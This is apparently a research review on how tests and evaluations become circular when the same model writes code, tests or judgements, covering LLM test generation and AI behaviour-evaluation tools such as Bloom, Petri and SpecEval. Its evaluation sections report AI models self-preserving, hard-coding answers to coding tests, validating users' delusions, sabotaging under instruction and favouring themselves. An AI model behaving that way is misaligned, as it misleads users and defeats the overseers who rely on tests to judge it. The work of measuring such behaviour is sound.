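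Altogether the tests exposed 26 errors, though no suite found them all. Thirteen were programming errors, and people found about as many of these without the model as with it. Eleven were requirements errors, meaning that fixing them required changing the charts. Suites based on the model found two to six times as many of these as the other suites. The remaining two errors were in the model.

The automatic suites had over six times as many tests as the best handmade collection but found only three more errors, which Pretschner and colleagues report as an 11 per cent gain. The extra errors arose in situations so odd that a human tester would probably not have thought of them, and the car experts judged these situations unlikely.

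The model probably helped with requirements errors because writing it meant settling cases that the message sequence charts leave open. A chart shows one exchange that may occur and doesn't specify what happens if, say, a device replies late. An executable model has to do something in that case, so whoever writes it has to find out the right response. Tests from the model can then include the late reply, which a tester with only the charts has little reason to try.

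Writing an explicit specification is useful whatever the tests later find, because it can reveal gaps in the requirements. Someone formalising the shop's refund policy would have to define both the person returning an item and the owner of the card, and might then notice that these can be different people. But this only helps if the modeller notices the gap and asks someone who knows the answer. The two errors in the controller model came from mistaken requirements that the modellers had not caught.

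The tests exposed those two errors because the outside company's program differed from the model. If the researchers had generated the program from the model, it would have contained the same two errors and passed. But a working code generator would probably have avoided most of the other 24 errors, since all of them were places where the handwritten program didn't follow the model. Using the same model for the program and the tests may therefore produce a better program while making the remaining errors harder to find.

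The study covered one system at an early stage of development. Different people wrote the suites, so skill may explain some of the differences between them. The researchers could not check the causes of failures in the other company's code, so they grouped failures into distinct errors by their symptoms.

### Tests written after the code

A language model that tests a program it has just written is in a similar position to an engineer who extracts a model from finished code. To measure the effect, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked five language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve Python problems from three public benchmarks. From ten attempts at each problem, they kept a program that gave wrong outputs but passed at least half of the benchmark's own tests, choosing the one that failed the fewest if several qualified.

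The models then wrote tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. When a model wrote the tests in the conversation that already contained the faulty program, the tests detected about 14 per cent of the faults. When it started a new conversation and saw only the problem description, the rate was 25 per cent. All five models did better in the new conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

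Giving the model the description along with the code did not undo the effect. The resulting tests were only about 2 percentage points better than tests written from the code alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Konstantinou and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their own tests. In each case, the tests detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone.

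The damage seems to be mainly to the judge. Konstantinou and colleagues separately counted how often a test triggered a fault, meaning that the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs for the test's input. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most. A model that has seen the code may therefore choose an input that reveals the fault, then record the faulty program's answer as the expected one. This is an inference, because the study did not assess the expected outputs directly.

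The detection rates are low partly because the chosen faults were hard to find and the models were fairly small, so the comparison is more informative than the rates. Even with a new conversation, though, three quarters of the faults went undetected.

Coding agents, language models that can read and edit whole software projects, also rely on existing code when they should not. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a written requirement, a project and an implementation of the requirement, and asked them to write test scenarios and reusable checks. They told the agents to treat the requirement as the standard, but did not tell them whether the implementation satisfied it. The researchers then ran the checks on several other versions of the code, including some that met the requirement in different ways and one that violated it.

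Even the best agent's checks judged every version correctly in at most 63 per cent of the 291 tasks. Poor scenarios accounted for at most 33 to 42 per cent of failures, depending on the agent, so the checks were the larger problem. Many checks rejected acceptable alternatives because they tested for details of the supplied implementation that the requirement did not mention. When the supplied implementation violated the requirement, the agents' success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Copying from the code can therefore make a judge too strict if the code is right, or too lenient if it is wrong.

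Some test-writing systems make this worse by discarding every new test that the current program fails. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, notes that this can remove the tests that expose a defect. The filter makes sense for detecting future changes, but only if the current program is correct.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

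Hiding the code from the tester doesn't help if the coder and the tester would misread the problem in the same way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, argue that test suites written by language models reflect the models' own errors. They had open-weight models write 50 tests, with expected outputs, for each of many programming-contest problems. Many tests were invalid, and the suites often detected fewer than 60 per cent of faulty programs. The models' own solutions passed these tests easily, but where official tests existed, the same solutions scored much worse on them.

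Correct expected outputs solve only part of this problem. LiveCodeBench, a widely used coding benchmark, uses language models to help produce test inputs but takes the expected outputs from a correct solution. Ma and colleagues submitted model-written programs that had passed its tests to LeetCode, a programming site with its own test suite. LeetCode's tests revealed errors in 20 per cent of the programs for medium problems and 40 per cent of those for hard ones. LiveCodeBench's expected outputs were correct, but its inputs did not trigger these errors.

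Ma and colleagues also found that errors in model-written programs cluster tightly and vary much less than human errors. Test suites made mostly by language models missed bugs in human code particularly often. By itself, this is weak evidence that a model's code and tests share a blind spot, because it suggests that the tests were better at finding model-like errors than human ones. The LeetCode result is more directly relevant to developers who use language models to write code.

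Human mistakes turned out to be a good source of tests. Ma and colleagues gave a language model correct human solutions, along with failed submissions and their corrected versions, and had it look for inputs that would distinguish the correct programs from the faulty ones. On one set of contest problems, 50 such tests detected about 94 per cent of faulty programs, compared with 83 per cent for 100 tests with random inputs.

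Using different language models gives limited redundancy. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs by twelve models for 224 contest-style problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, much as Knight and Leveson had found for human programmers. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the gain was less than 30 per cent of what independent failures would have allowed.

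Nogueira and colleagues also inspected the faulty code by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same fault. If a developer had one language model write the refund program and another write a second version to supply expected outputs, the two programs would probably share some faults and differ in others.

### A tester in a separate conversation

Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that an agent's own tests should not count as evidence that its program is ready for release. If the agent misreads a specification S as S′ and writes both the program and the tests from S′, the program can pass the tests even though both contradict S. A second agent avoids this only if it does not pick up S′ from the first agent's code, notes or tests.

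Sion and April therefore propose a verifier that starts in a separate context, in practice a new conversation. It reads the specification and the function names, and finishes writing a set of tests before it sees any code. If a test fails, the builder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the broken requirement, but never the test itself. This makes it harder for the builder to adjust the program to pass the tests without fixing the fault.

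The researchers tested part of this argument in a study with preregistered main hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings and equipment loans. The researchers planted 46 faults in correct versions of these services and checked which ones different sets of tests caught. The builder's tests detected 85 per cent on average. A verifier using the same language model in a new conversation detected 95 per cent. It did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34.

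The builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the code and the tests could not have shared a misreading. The builder had left some correct behaviour untested. For example, it correctly tied a payment's retry key to the user rather than the login session but wrote no test for this, so a later change could have broken it without any of the builder's tests failing. The study therefore supports using a second tester, but it does not show that a new conversation corrects a shared misreading.

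The verifier also had more help than the builder. After finishing its first tests, it could read the code and received altered versions of the program that those tests had failed to catch, so that it could add more tests. Some of the improvement may come from this extra work and not from the separate conversation. A verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, detected 85 per cent, no better than the builder. Sion and April used only one pair of models, so they cannot tell whether the cause was the provider or the model's ability.

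A separate tester can introduce its own errors. Between 0.7 and 2.3 per cent of the verifiers' tests wrongly failed a correct program. Even at these rates, a release rule that required every test to pass would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs with the same-model verifier. That count excludes failures caused by a bug in the researchers' test software.

The verifier was also useful before it ran any tests. Working from the specification alone, it produced at least one open question in 91 per cent of runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points unclear in the documents service, and the verifier's questions often covered some of them, such as what "case-insensitive" means for letters outside the basic English set. These points never came up in the builder's tests. As with the network controller, working out how to test a requirement can reveal that it is incomplete.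 No verifier produced a question about whether an administrator may read everybody's documents, though the researchers had that question in mind.

### What the tester needs to know

A tester without the right information can miss faults even in a new conversation. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had language models write small functions from brief descriptions that left out some edge cases. Another model then wrote tests without seeing the code. Along with the brief description, it received either an instruction to test edge cases or a full list of rules. The model that wrote the code repaired it when a test failed, and Haeri and Ghelichi evaluated the final code with a separate handwritten test suite.

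The final code was correct 38 percentage points more often when the test writer had the rules. Without the rules, doubling the number of tests barely helped. The information mattered much more than its format. When Haeri and Ghelichi also tried giving the test writer the same rules in an ordinary paragraph, its tests caught 27 of 30 bugs. They caught all 30 when it had a checklist, but only 2 when it had a test plan without any rules.

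These experiments somewhat favour the rules, because the rules and the final judge agree about the edge cases that the brief description omits. On six further tasks, where the edge cases came from published standards, tests written with the rules caught every bug, compared with 32 per cent for tests written without them. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), however, reports that test suites written by language models detected at most about 30 per cent of faults, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the right behaviour. The rules in Haeri and Ghelichi's tasks were short and directly concerned the missing cases, which may explain much of the difference.

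### Whether an executable specification removes circularity

A language model may misapply even a complete list of rules. If the specification is executable, an ordinary program applies the rules, so the verdict doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Zietsman (2026) argues that using an executable specification removes the circularity from automated code review. Without an outside reference, a language model that reviews code can only compare the code with itself and with what the model learned in training.

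Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five functions with one planted bug apiece. Language models reviewed each function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman ran executable scenarios, written in advance, that stated the right result for particular inputs.

The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule or an off-by-one error in dividing a list into pages. Claude reviewed code that Claude had written, to test the hypothesis that it would overlook its own kind of error. It found all five bugs in every run. Zietsman accepted that this went against the hypothesis and narrowed it to bugs that only specialist knowledge would reveal.

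The second experiment used bugs that violated conventions in fields such as insurance and finance. At first, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude had a specification after all. After Zietsman replaced the comments with neutral ones, Claude still found three bugs in every run and another in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known dates. Instead, it flagged a sorting assumption and reported that the code was correct.

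For the third experiment, Zietsman used four AI reviewers, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, although Amazon's was built on an Anthropic model. In 20 runs, none of them detected that a function broke a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis. Another function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini detected the swap in every run, while all five Claude runs described the swapped times as the official rule.

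The executable scenarios caught all 15 bugs, but this score means little because the scenarios tested exactly the places where the bugs had been planted, an unfair advantage that Zietsman acknowledges. The experiments don't show how often a specification written before the code would happen to include the right case. They are better evidence of what language models miss when they lack the relevant rule, though 15 chosen bugs can't show how common such misses are.

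In the fuel example, the correct reserve is 30 minutes for a jet and 45 for a piston aircraft. The faulty program will always fail a scenario that requires 30 minutes for a jet, however plausible its code looks to a reviewer. To that extent, an executable specification does remove the circularity from checking the code.

But if Claude had also written the scenario, it would probably have required 45 minutes for a jet, judging by its reviews, so the faulty program would have passed and a correct one would have failed. Zietsman acknowledges this general problem in a category for specification defects, where the tests confirm "the wrong thing", and recommends user testing and observation of real use to find them. The scenario is independent of Claude's mistake only if its author gets the 30 minutes from another source, such as the aviation rules.

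## From a written behaviour description to scenarios and scores

Researchers who test whether a chatbot flatters people or encourages delusions describe the behaviour in ordinary prose, because no short program can detect it. Increasingly, they have language models interpret the description, invent scenarios, play the users and score the results. How a model interprets a few sentences can therefore affect every stage of the test.

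### Bloom's four stages

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from Anthropic that builds tests for one behaviour at a time. The researcher writes a configuration file, called the seed, containing a description of the behaviour, any example conversations, and settings such as which language model to use at each stage. One description defines delusional sycophancy as an AI validating a user's "fantastical or psychotic beliefs" instead of bringing the conversation back to reality.

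In the first stage, understanding, a language model reads the description and the examples, then writes a longer account of the behaviour, including how it might appear and why it matters. In the second stage, ideation, a model invents scenarios, each with a situation, a user, the target's instructions and an example of how the behaviour might appear. In a scenario for delusional sycophancy, the user might believe they have a telepathic link with a pet.

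In the rollout stage, a model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the target uses, such as a database. The conversation ends when this model decides that the target has shown the behaviour, or when it reaches its maximum length. In the judgment stage, a model reads the conversation and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the target showed the behaviour. Another model then writes a report on all the conversations.

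The researcher's description enters at the understanding stage, and Bloom reuses the resulting account later to keep the models on topic and stop them from refusing to take part. A mistake in that account can therefore affect both the scenarios and the scores, like a mistake in the engineer's notes about the 30-day rule. If the account treated "fantastical beliefs" as beliefs about the supernatural, ideation might produce telepathic pets and ghosts, but no user who thinks the neighbours are poisoning the water. The judge might also give a low score to a target that encouraged such a user. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to read some sample tests before running many, but this would catch the mistake only if the reader noticed that such users were missing.

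Bloom's main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations, or runs, that score 7 or more:

elicitation rate = (runs with a score of 7 or more) / (all runs)

The rate counts only runs that score 7 or higher. A hundred runs that all score 6 have a rate of 0, while fifty runs that score 7 and fifty that score 1 have a combined rate of 50 per cent, despite a lower average score. Bloom can also report the average. Neither figure estimates how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to elicit it.

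Gupta and colleagues released results for 16 models and four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, sabotage under instruction, self-preservation, and a model's tendency to favour itself when it should be neutral. For each model and behaviour, Bloom generated three sets of 100 runs. Anthropic reports delusional sycophancy rates of 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator at every stage, so any peculiarity in how it interprets the descriptions could affect all the results. It was also one of the models tested, with a self-preservation rate of 85 per cent.

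### What the planted quirks validate

Nobody knows how often a real model shows these behaviours, so Bloom's rates can't be compared with correct ones. Gupta and colleagues instead chose ten quirks, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to behave accordingly. They hid these instructions from the models that played the user and judged the results. Bloom then ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times.

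For nine of the ten quirks, Bloom clearly separated the two models. Anthropic's chart gives these approximate elicitation rates for four of them:

| Quirk | Ordinary model | Instructed model |
|---|---|---|
| Defends inanimate objects | 0% | 68–72% |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 0% | 43–45% |
| Hard-codes the answers to coding tests | 39% | 86–87% |
| Promotes itself | 65% | 57% |

Self-promotion was the exception. Gupta and colleagues read the conversations and concluded that the ordinary model really did promote itself about as often as the instructed one.

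The researchers planted each quirk using the exact description from which its tests were generated, so the same text determined what the target did, what the generator tried to provoke and what the judge looked for. Passing this basic test shows that Bloom can take a description through all four stages, produce situations in which the behaviour appears, and recognise it. The low rates for some ordinary models show that the judge doesn't give everything a high score.

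However, the experiment can't reveal a fault in the description, for the same reason that tests can't reveal a fault in a formal model when engineers generate both the tests and the program from it. If a researcher is worried about flattery in general but describes only praise for the user's work, Bloom can separate the two models perfectly without testing praise for the user's character.

A quirk a model picked up in training may also be harder to find than one produced by explicit instructions. It might appear only in situations the description doesn't mention. A stricter experiment would have one person write the test description and another write the planted instructions, both starting from the same general concern. Some of the disagreements would then probably come from gaps in the description.

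### Checking the judge against people

Gupta and colleagues also compared Bloom's scores with their own. They hand-scored 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours and had 11 language models judge the same conversations. Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86. A rank correlation of 1 means two judges put the conversations in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

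Forty conversations are enough to show that some judges are much better than others, but too few to measure the correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could be between about 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers chose conversations from across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation because extreme cases are easy to rank. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which they acknowledge probably helped those models.

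A rank correlation doesn't show whether one judge is consistently stricter. Opus 4.1 could score every conversation two points too low and still have a perfect correlation, but a conversation that deserved an 8 would get a 6 and no longer count towards the elicitation rate. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues divided the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends. In a separate experiment, Claude judges almost always gave a conversation the same score when they judged it again, whereas GPT-5 often changed its score. This makes results from the Claude judges more repeatable, but it doesn't show that their scores are correct.

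The comparison with people covers only conversations that Bloom produced, so it supports the judge's scores but provides no information about scenarios that Bloom never generated.

### How much the tester affects the result

The same target can get very different scores depending on which model plays the user. For each of three planted quirks, Gupta and colleagues ran one set of scenarios with four models playing the user in turn and Opus 4.1 always as the judge. One quirk makes the target increasingly excitable as a conversation goes on. When GPT-5 played the user, the model instructed to show this quirk scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one. The difference was about 6 points with the other models, so someone who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk hardly existed.

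The written instructions alone may not determine what a tester finds. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave automated auditors the same instructions but varied the accompanying material, such as a real codebase or transcripts, and reports that the behaviour the auditors elicit can depend on that material.

The choice of model also affects which scenarios are generated. Gupta and colleagues used different models to generate sets of 100 questions from OpenAI's definition of political bias. Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic slant than the others did, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. Claude's and Grok's questions mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5's and Kimi's were mostly about policy. Combining several generators would even out some of these differences. But no model or setting produced many questions about culture, one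 of the three types the researchers counted, so switching or combining generators would not have fixed that shortage.

Changing the evaluation's settings can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues compared four Claude models on their tendency to favour themselves. They used Kendall's W to measure how consistent the ranking was across settings, where 1 means every setting produces the same ranking and 0 means the rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.66 when they changed the number of example conversations and 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversations. It was only 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluator reasoned, which is too low to distinguish from chance with four models and four settings. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every case, but the order of the other three varied considerably.

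The scoring rule in that study could also count chance choices as bias. The target saw several poems, code samples or interviews, one of them labelled as its own, and chose the best. The judge counted any choice of the labelled option as bias, whatever reason the target gave. With three equally good poems, a model that chose at random would pick the labelled one a third of the time and appear biased each time. The evaluation that Anthropic had published with Sonnet 4.5 avoided this by measuring how much more often a model chose an option once the label was attached. Bloom ranked the four models in the same order as that evaluation, but the researchers had given it examples that imitated the evaluation's format.

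### Bloom and Petri in 2026

Anthropic has a broader testing tool, Petri, which takes instructions for a scenario and checks the resulting conversation for many kinds of bad behaviour. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. This could partly compensate for Bloom's dependence on a description, because Petri may find behaviour that nobody had thought to describe.

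In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made it harder for targets to recognise that they were in a test. In May, Anthropic combined Bloom with Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A new add-on called Dish can test the target with its real system prompt and surrounding software, so the generator doesn't have to invent them. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

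Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes the combined version, in which evaluators can assign different models to write scenarios, play the user and judge. In the documentation's example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the first two jobs and Claude Opus 4.6 judges. But the ideation stage now writes both the scenarios and the judge's scoring guide, which includes what each range of scores means for the behaviour being tested. If the model that writes the scenarios understands flattery too narrowly, it can write that definition into the guide, and even a judge from another company would then apply it.

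The stages also produce readable files that people can edit. Meridian Labs recommends reading the account from the understanding stage, and correcting it if necessary, before generating scenarios. One correction there can improve both the scenarios and the scoring guide. Researchers can also add their own scenarios, or give the judge extra guidance that the generator doesn't see. The target's special instructions have a separate field from the description, so a researcher could easily plant a quirk using words that the description doesn't use.

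### Testing models against their developers' own rules

With Bloom, the person running the test writes the description. *SpecEval* instead used documents that developers had published: OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, and the 2022 rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. It divided these documents into 118 statements and produced 20 test prompts for each, 2,360 in all.

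For each statement, a test-making model proposed scenarios and wrote prompts for them. One scenario for the statement that the model should be "rationally optimistic", for example, involves a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. A target model answered each prompt. A judge model wrote scoring instructions based on the statement and general instructions, then scored the answer from 1 to 5. The test-making model could then use the scores to choose better scenarios, over three rounds. GPT-4.1 did all three jobs during this process, so the search concentrated on weaknesses that GPT-4.1 found in its own answers and was not guided by any found only in Claude.

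The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the researchers filtered the prompts. According to the main text, they chose prompts whose answers' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5. The pseudocode keeps prompts whose answers scored below 3, then fills any remaining places with the next-lowest-scoring ones. A caption describes the score as a measure of the prompt's quality, not the answer's. If the pseudocode is right, the final set contains the prompts that GPT-4.1 handled worst, and compliance on more typical prompts would probably be higher.

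In the final audit, 16 models answered the prompts, and a judge decided whether each answer complied with the statement. The judge also saw examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI had published such examples. For the other two documents, the researchers had to expand the wording and add examples, so those tests partly reflect the researchers' interpretation.

The main results use a developer's model both as the target and as the judge, with that developer's own rules. *SpecEval* calls the score three-way consistency:

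| Developer | Share of answers that its own model accepted |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 75.9% |
| Google | 64% |

The idea is that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in the opinion of the developer's own judge. A low score shows a problem with the answers, the judge or the rules. A high score is weaker evidence, because the model and the judge may misread a rule in the same way. The scores also don't rank developers fairly, because each had different rules. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models.

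Scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar, with only small signs of judges favouring their own companies' models, so the results are less likely to be due to the peculiarities of one judge. But adding judges doesn't fix flaws in the specification they all apply. Under OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm, the model should give generic advice and a disclaimer, and not be prescriptive. In one test, the user's friend is unconscious beside a swimming pool, an ambulance is on its way, and the user asks for detailed CPR instructions. Models from all three companies explained what to do, and all the judges marked them as non-compliant.

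The researchers noticed this problem because the scores for that statement were low and they read the judges' explanations. They concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. A rule worded too leniently would have produced high scores, which give people less reason to read the explanations.

The human checks were limited. The researchers reviewed a small random sample of prompts for quality and realism. They also paid three people to label 60 answers, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

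kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Between pairs of people, kappa was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, so two of the three pairs agreed about as often as chance would predict. The researchers blame the low values on the large share of compliant answers. If two people each label 95 per cent of answers as compliant at random, they will agree on about 90 per cent and still have a kappa of 0. The judges agreed with each person at least as well as the other people did on average, but this is a very low standard. The instructions asked people to consider only whether the answer complied with the statement, so they did not check the statement itself.

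*SpecEval* tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. OpenAI's own audit, which Guo and Wolfe published in March 2026, is newer and involved more human checking. It has 596 prompts for 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 and other models helped write them, but at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. In one prompt, the developer has instructed the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from, so the model must still write only one to comply.

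The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer complies if the median score is 6 or 7. Compliance rose from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The grader gave itself the highest score, which could be self-bias, but GPT-5 Thinking may also follow the rules best. Guo and Wolfe warn that part of the improvement is due to OpenAI changing the Model Spec after training the older models. They also call the test low-resolution, with fewer than three prompts on average for each part of the document and no trick questions.

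Chan wants developers to report how well their models follow their specifications, but warns that publishing these scores could encourage developers to make difficult rules vaguer or leave them out. The scenarios would then be easier and the judging more lenient, so compliance scores could rise without any change in the model.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes its prompts from existing benchmarks instead of the document, and matches them to safety claims that developers have made about their models. Whether refusal is the right behaviour to check for is a separate decision. If a model starts complying with a harmful request, for example, this counts against a claim that it refuses such requests, but may be irrelevant to another claim. Prompts written for another purpose may cover cases the developer did not think of, although those that match no claim are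 dropped. The matching also shows which claims have no test, which can't be seen from the size of a benchmark.

### Expected answers from tool descriptions

A specification may describe what a system can do but not what it should do. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) uses this kind of document to create tests for AI agents. Its pipeline, developed at Apple, reads a list of tools in a standard format called the Model Context Protocol. The list gives each tool's name, a short description, and the parameters it accepts. It does not include what users will want from the tools, so a language model has to guess.

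The model first writes a fuller explanation of each tool. It then invents simple and complex scenarios, and for each one it writes both the user's request and the exact sequence of tool calls that a good agent should make. It then makes up the tools' replies and splits some scenarios into longer conversations. Another program can run an agent on these scenarios and compare the agent's calls with the expected ones.

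Karumuri and colleagues tested only the scenarios and did not test any agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generated 337 scenarios from seven tool lists, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged them. The scenarios averaged 0.911 for correct use of tools and 0.855 for coherence, on a scale from 0 to 1. For six of the lists, every tool appeared in at least one scenario. For the largest list, which has 64 tools for the drawing program Illustrator, only 56 per cent of the tools appeared.

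The answer key contains many small mistakes that the averages don't show. Only 42 per cent of the records that the judge scored had completely correct parameters. In scenarios for the database Redis, for instance, the expected call often leaves out the expiry time even when the request implies one. If a user asks to store a login code for ten minutes and the answer key omits the expiry, a strict comparison will fail an agent that sets it correctly and pass one that makes the same mistake as the generator.

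The generator also added things that were not in the specification. In three scenarios for the version-control system Git, the expected calls included real Git commands that were not in the tool list, so no agent limited to the listed tools could make all the expected calls. These commands presumably came from the model's training data.

Karumuri and colleagues worry about circularity, that scenarios which "look good to an LLM" will score well whatever their real quality. One of their two replies is that the judge is more capable than the generator and finds specific faults instead of approving everything. This argument is less secure because the main text names the stronger model as the judge, while captions in the appendix name Flash Lite, which is also the generator.

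Their second reply was to check the scores with a judge from another company, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Its tool-use scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.79 and had almost exactly the same average. Wrong values were by far the most common parameter fault in both judges' results. The coherence scores matched much less closely, with a correlation of 0.42, and Qwen's were 0.16 lower on average. Without human scores, Karumuri and colleagues can't say which judge was right.

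The check makes it unlikely that the tool-use scores depend on a quirk of Gemini's. However, Qwen scored the same conversations under the same instructions, and neither judge was given evidence of how people really use the tools. If the generator had left out a common kind of request, both judges could still have approved everything it produced. Karumuri and colleagues list a comparison with human judgements as future work and recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to large differences.

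### Ruling out impossible scenarios

Alternatively, experts can build a more detailed specification, and software can then derive the scenarios from it. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes this for fields such as medicine. An ontology is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. Experts start with an existing ontology of infectious diseases and add facts about a real outbreak in 2019.

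They then set requirements for the chatbot, such as not increasing the risk of transmission, and divide each one into criteria that somebody can check in a single answer. One criterion is that the chatbot must ask whether a user is vaccinated if it doesn't know. Software combines the facts and criteria into scenarios and, to save experts' time, discards any that break the ontology's rules before an expert sees them. Hollek and colleagues give the example of a person who is immune to measles but has never been vaccinated or exposed to it.

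But such a person can exist. Antibodies from their mothers can make babies immune for some months after birth, and a parent might ask the chatbot about a baby during an outbreak. The rule also describes a person's actual condition, but a chatbot has only what the person writes. Someone who has had neither the vaccine nor measles may claim to be naturally immune and ask whether it is safe to take the bus. A chatbot that accepts the claim could put that person at risk. Unless the ontology distinguishes what is true from what a user believes, the rule will remove the scenario that would expose this fault.

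The judging is better protected because experts record the verdicts. For each criterion, an expert decides whether the chatbot passed, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the criteria capture the right things. An epidemiologist who read a conversation about natural immunity could therefore point out a missing criterion. This protection doesn't cover scenarios the software has already discarded.

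Nor would the coverage figure reveal the loss. Hollek and colleagues give more important criteria a larger weight and calculate:

coverage = (total weight of criteria with a verdict) / (total weight of all criteria)

If the vaccination criterion has a weight of 3 and two others have a weight of 1 each, testing only the first gives coverage of 60 per cent. Coverage is separate from the pass rate, so a lack of testing is visible even when the chatbot gives a few good answers. But a criterion counts as covered after a single verdict, no matter how many of its scenarios the software has discarded. Experts could look for mistaken rules by reading a random sample of the discarded scenarios, which would take far less time than reading them all.

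## When one language model sets the test and marks it

For its published Bloom results, Anthropic used one Claude model at every stage and also tested that model. A model that helps test itself might get a better result than it deserves. *Self-bias* is the amount by which a model's own test or verdict favours that model, compared with the verdicts of others. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measures how much self-bias comes from writing the test, from marking it, and from doing both. The paper mainly covers translation, where software can score the results without help from the models under test.

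### Three models and four languages

Xu and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In the main experiment, the models translated into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which they know much less well than English. For each language, each model wrote 200 texts with randomly chosen topics, styles and lengths. All three models then translated every text.

A model that did both jobs wrote the texts and then scored their translations from 1 to 6. To study test-writing alone, Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with MetricX-QE, a neural network that scores a translation without a correct one for comparison. MetricX-QE and Gemini both come from Google but are separate systems. To study marking alone, the researchers had the models judge translations of texts that people had written.

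For each text, the researchers turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. They then calculated:

self-bias of a model = (its average rank on its own test) − (the mean of its average ranks on the other models' tests)

A negative number means that the model ranks itself more favourably than its peers do. These are the average ranks over the four languages when each model both wrote and marked its test:

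| Test | Gemini's rank | GPT's rank | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's test | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT's test | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude's test | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Claude's rank is 1.123 on its own test and averages (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = 1.673 on the other two. Its self-bias is therefore 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550.

Each model came first on its own test. If we ignore each model's result on its own test, the remaining results fit a single order of Gemini, then GPT, then Claude. Claude's test put Gemini ahead of GPT, and someone who chose a translator using only that test would have picked Claude, which came last on both of the other tests.

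A difference of half a rank is larger than it may sound, because ties leave less room for the averages to differ. If every text had produced a clear first, second and third, each row would add up to 6. The rows add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so many translations must have tied for a place.

### Writing, marking and doing both

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
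| Marked a test that people wrote | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
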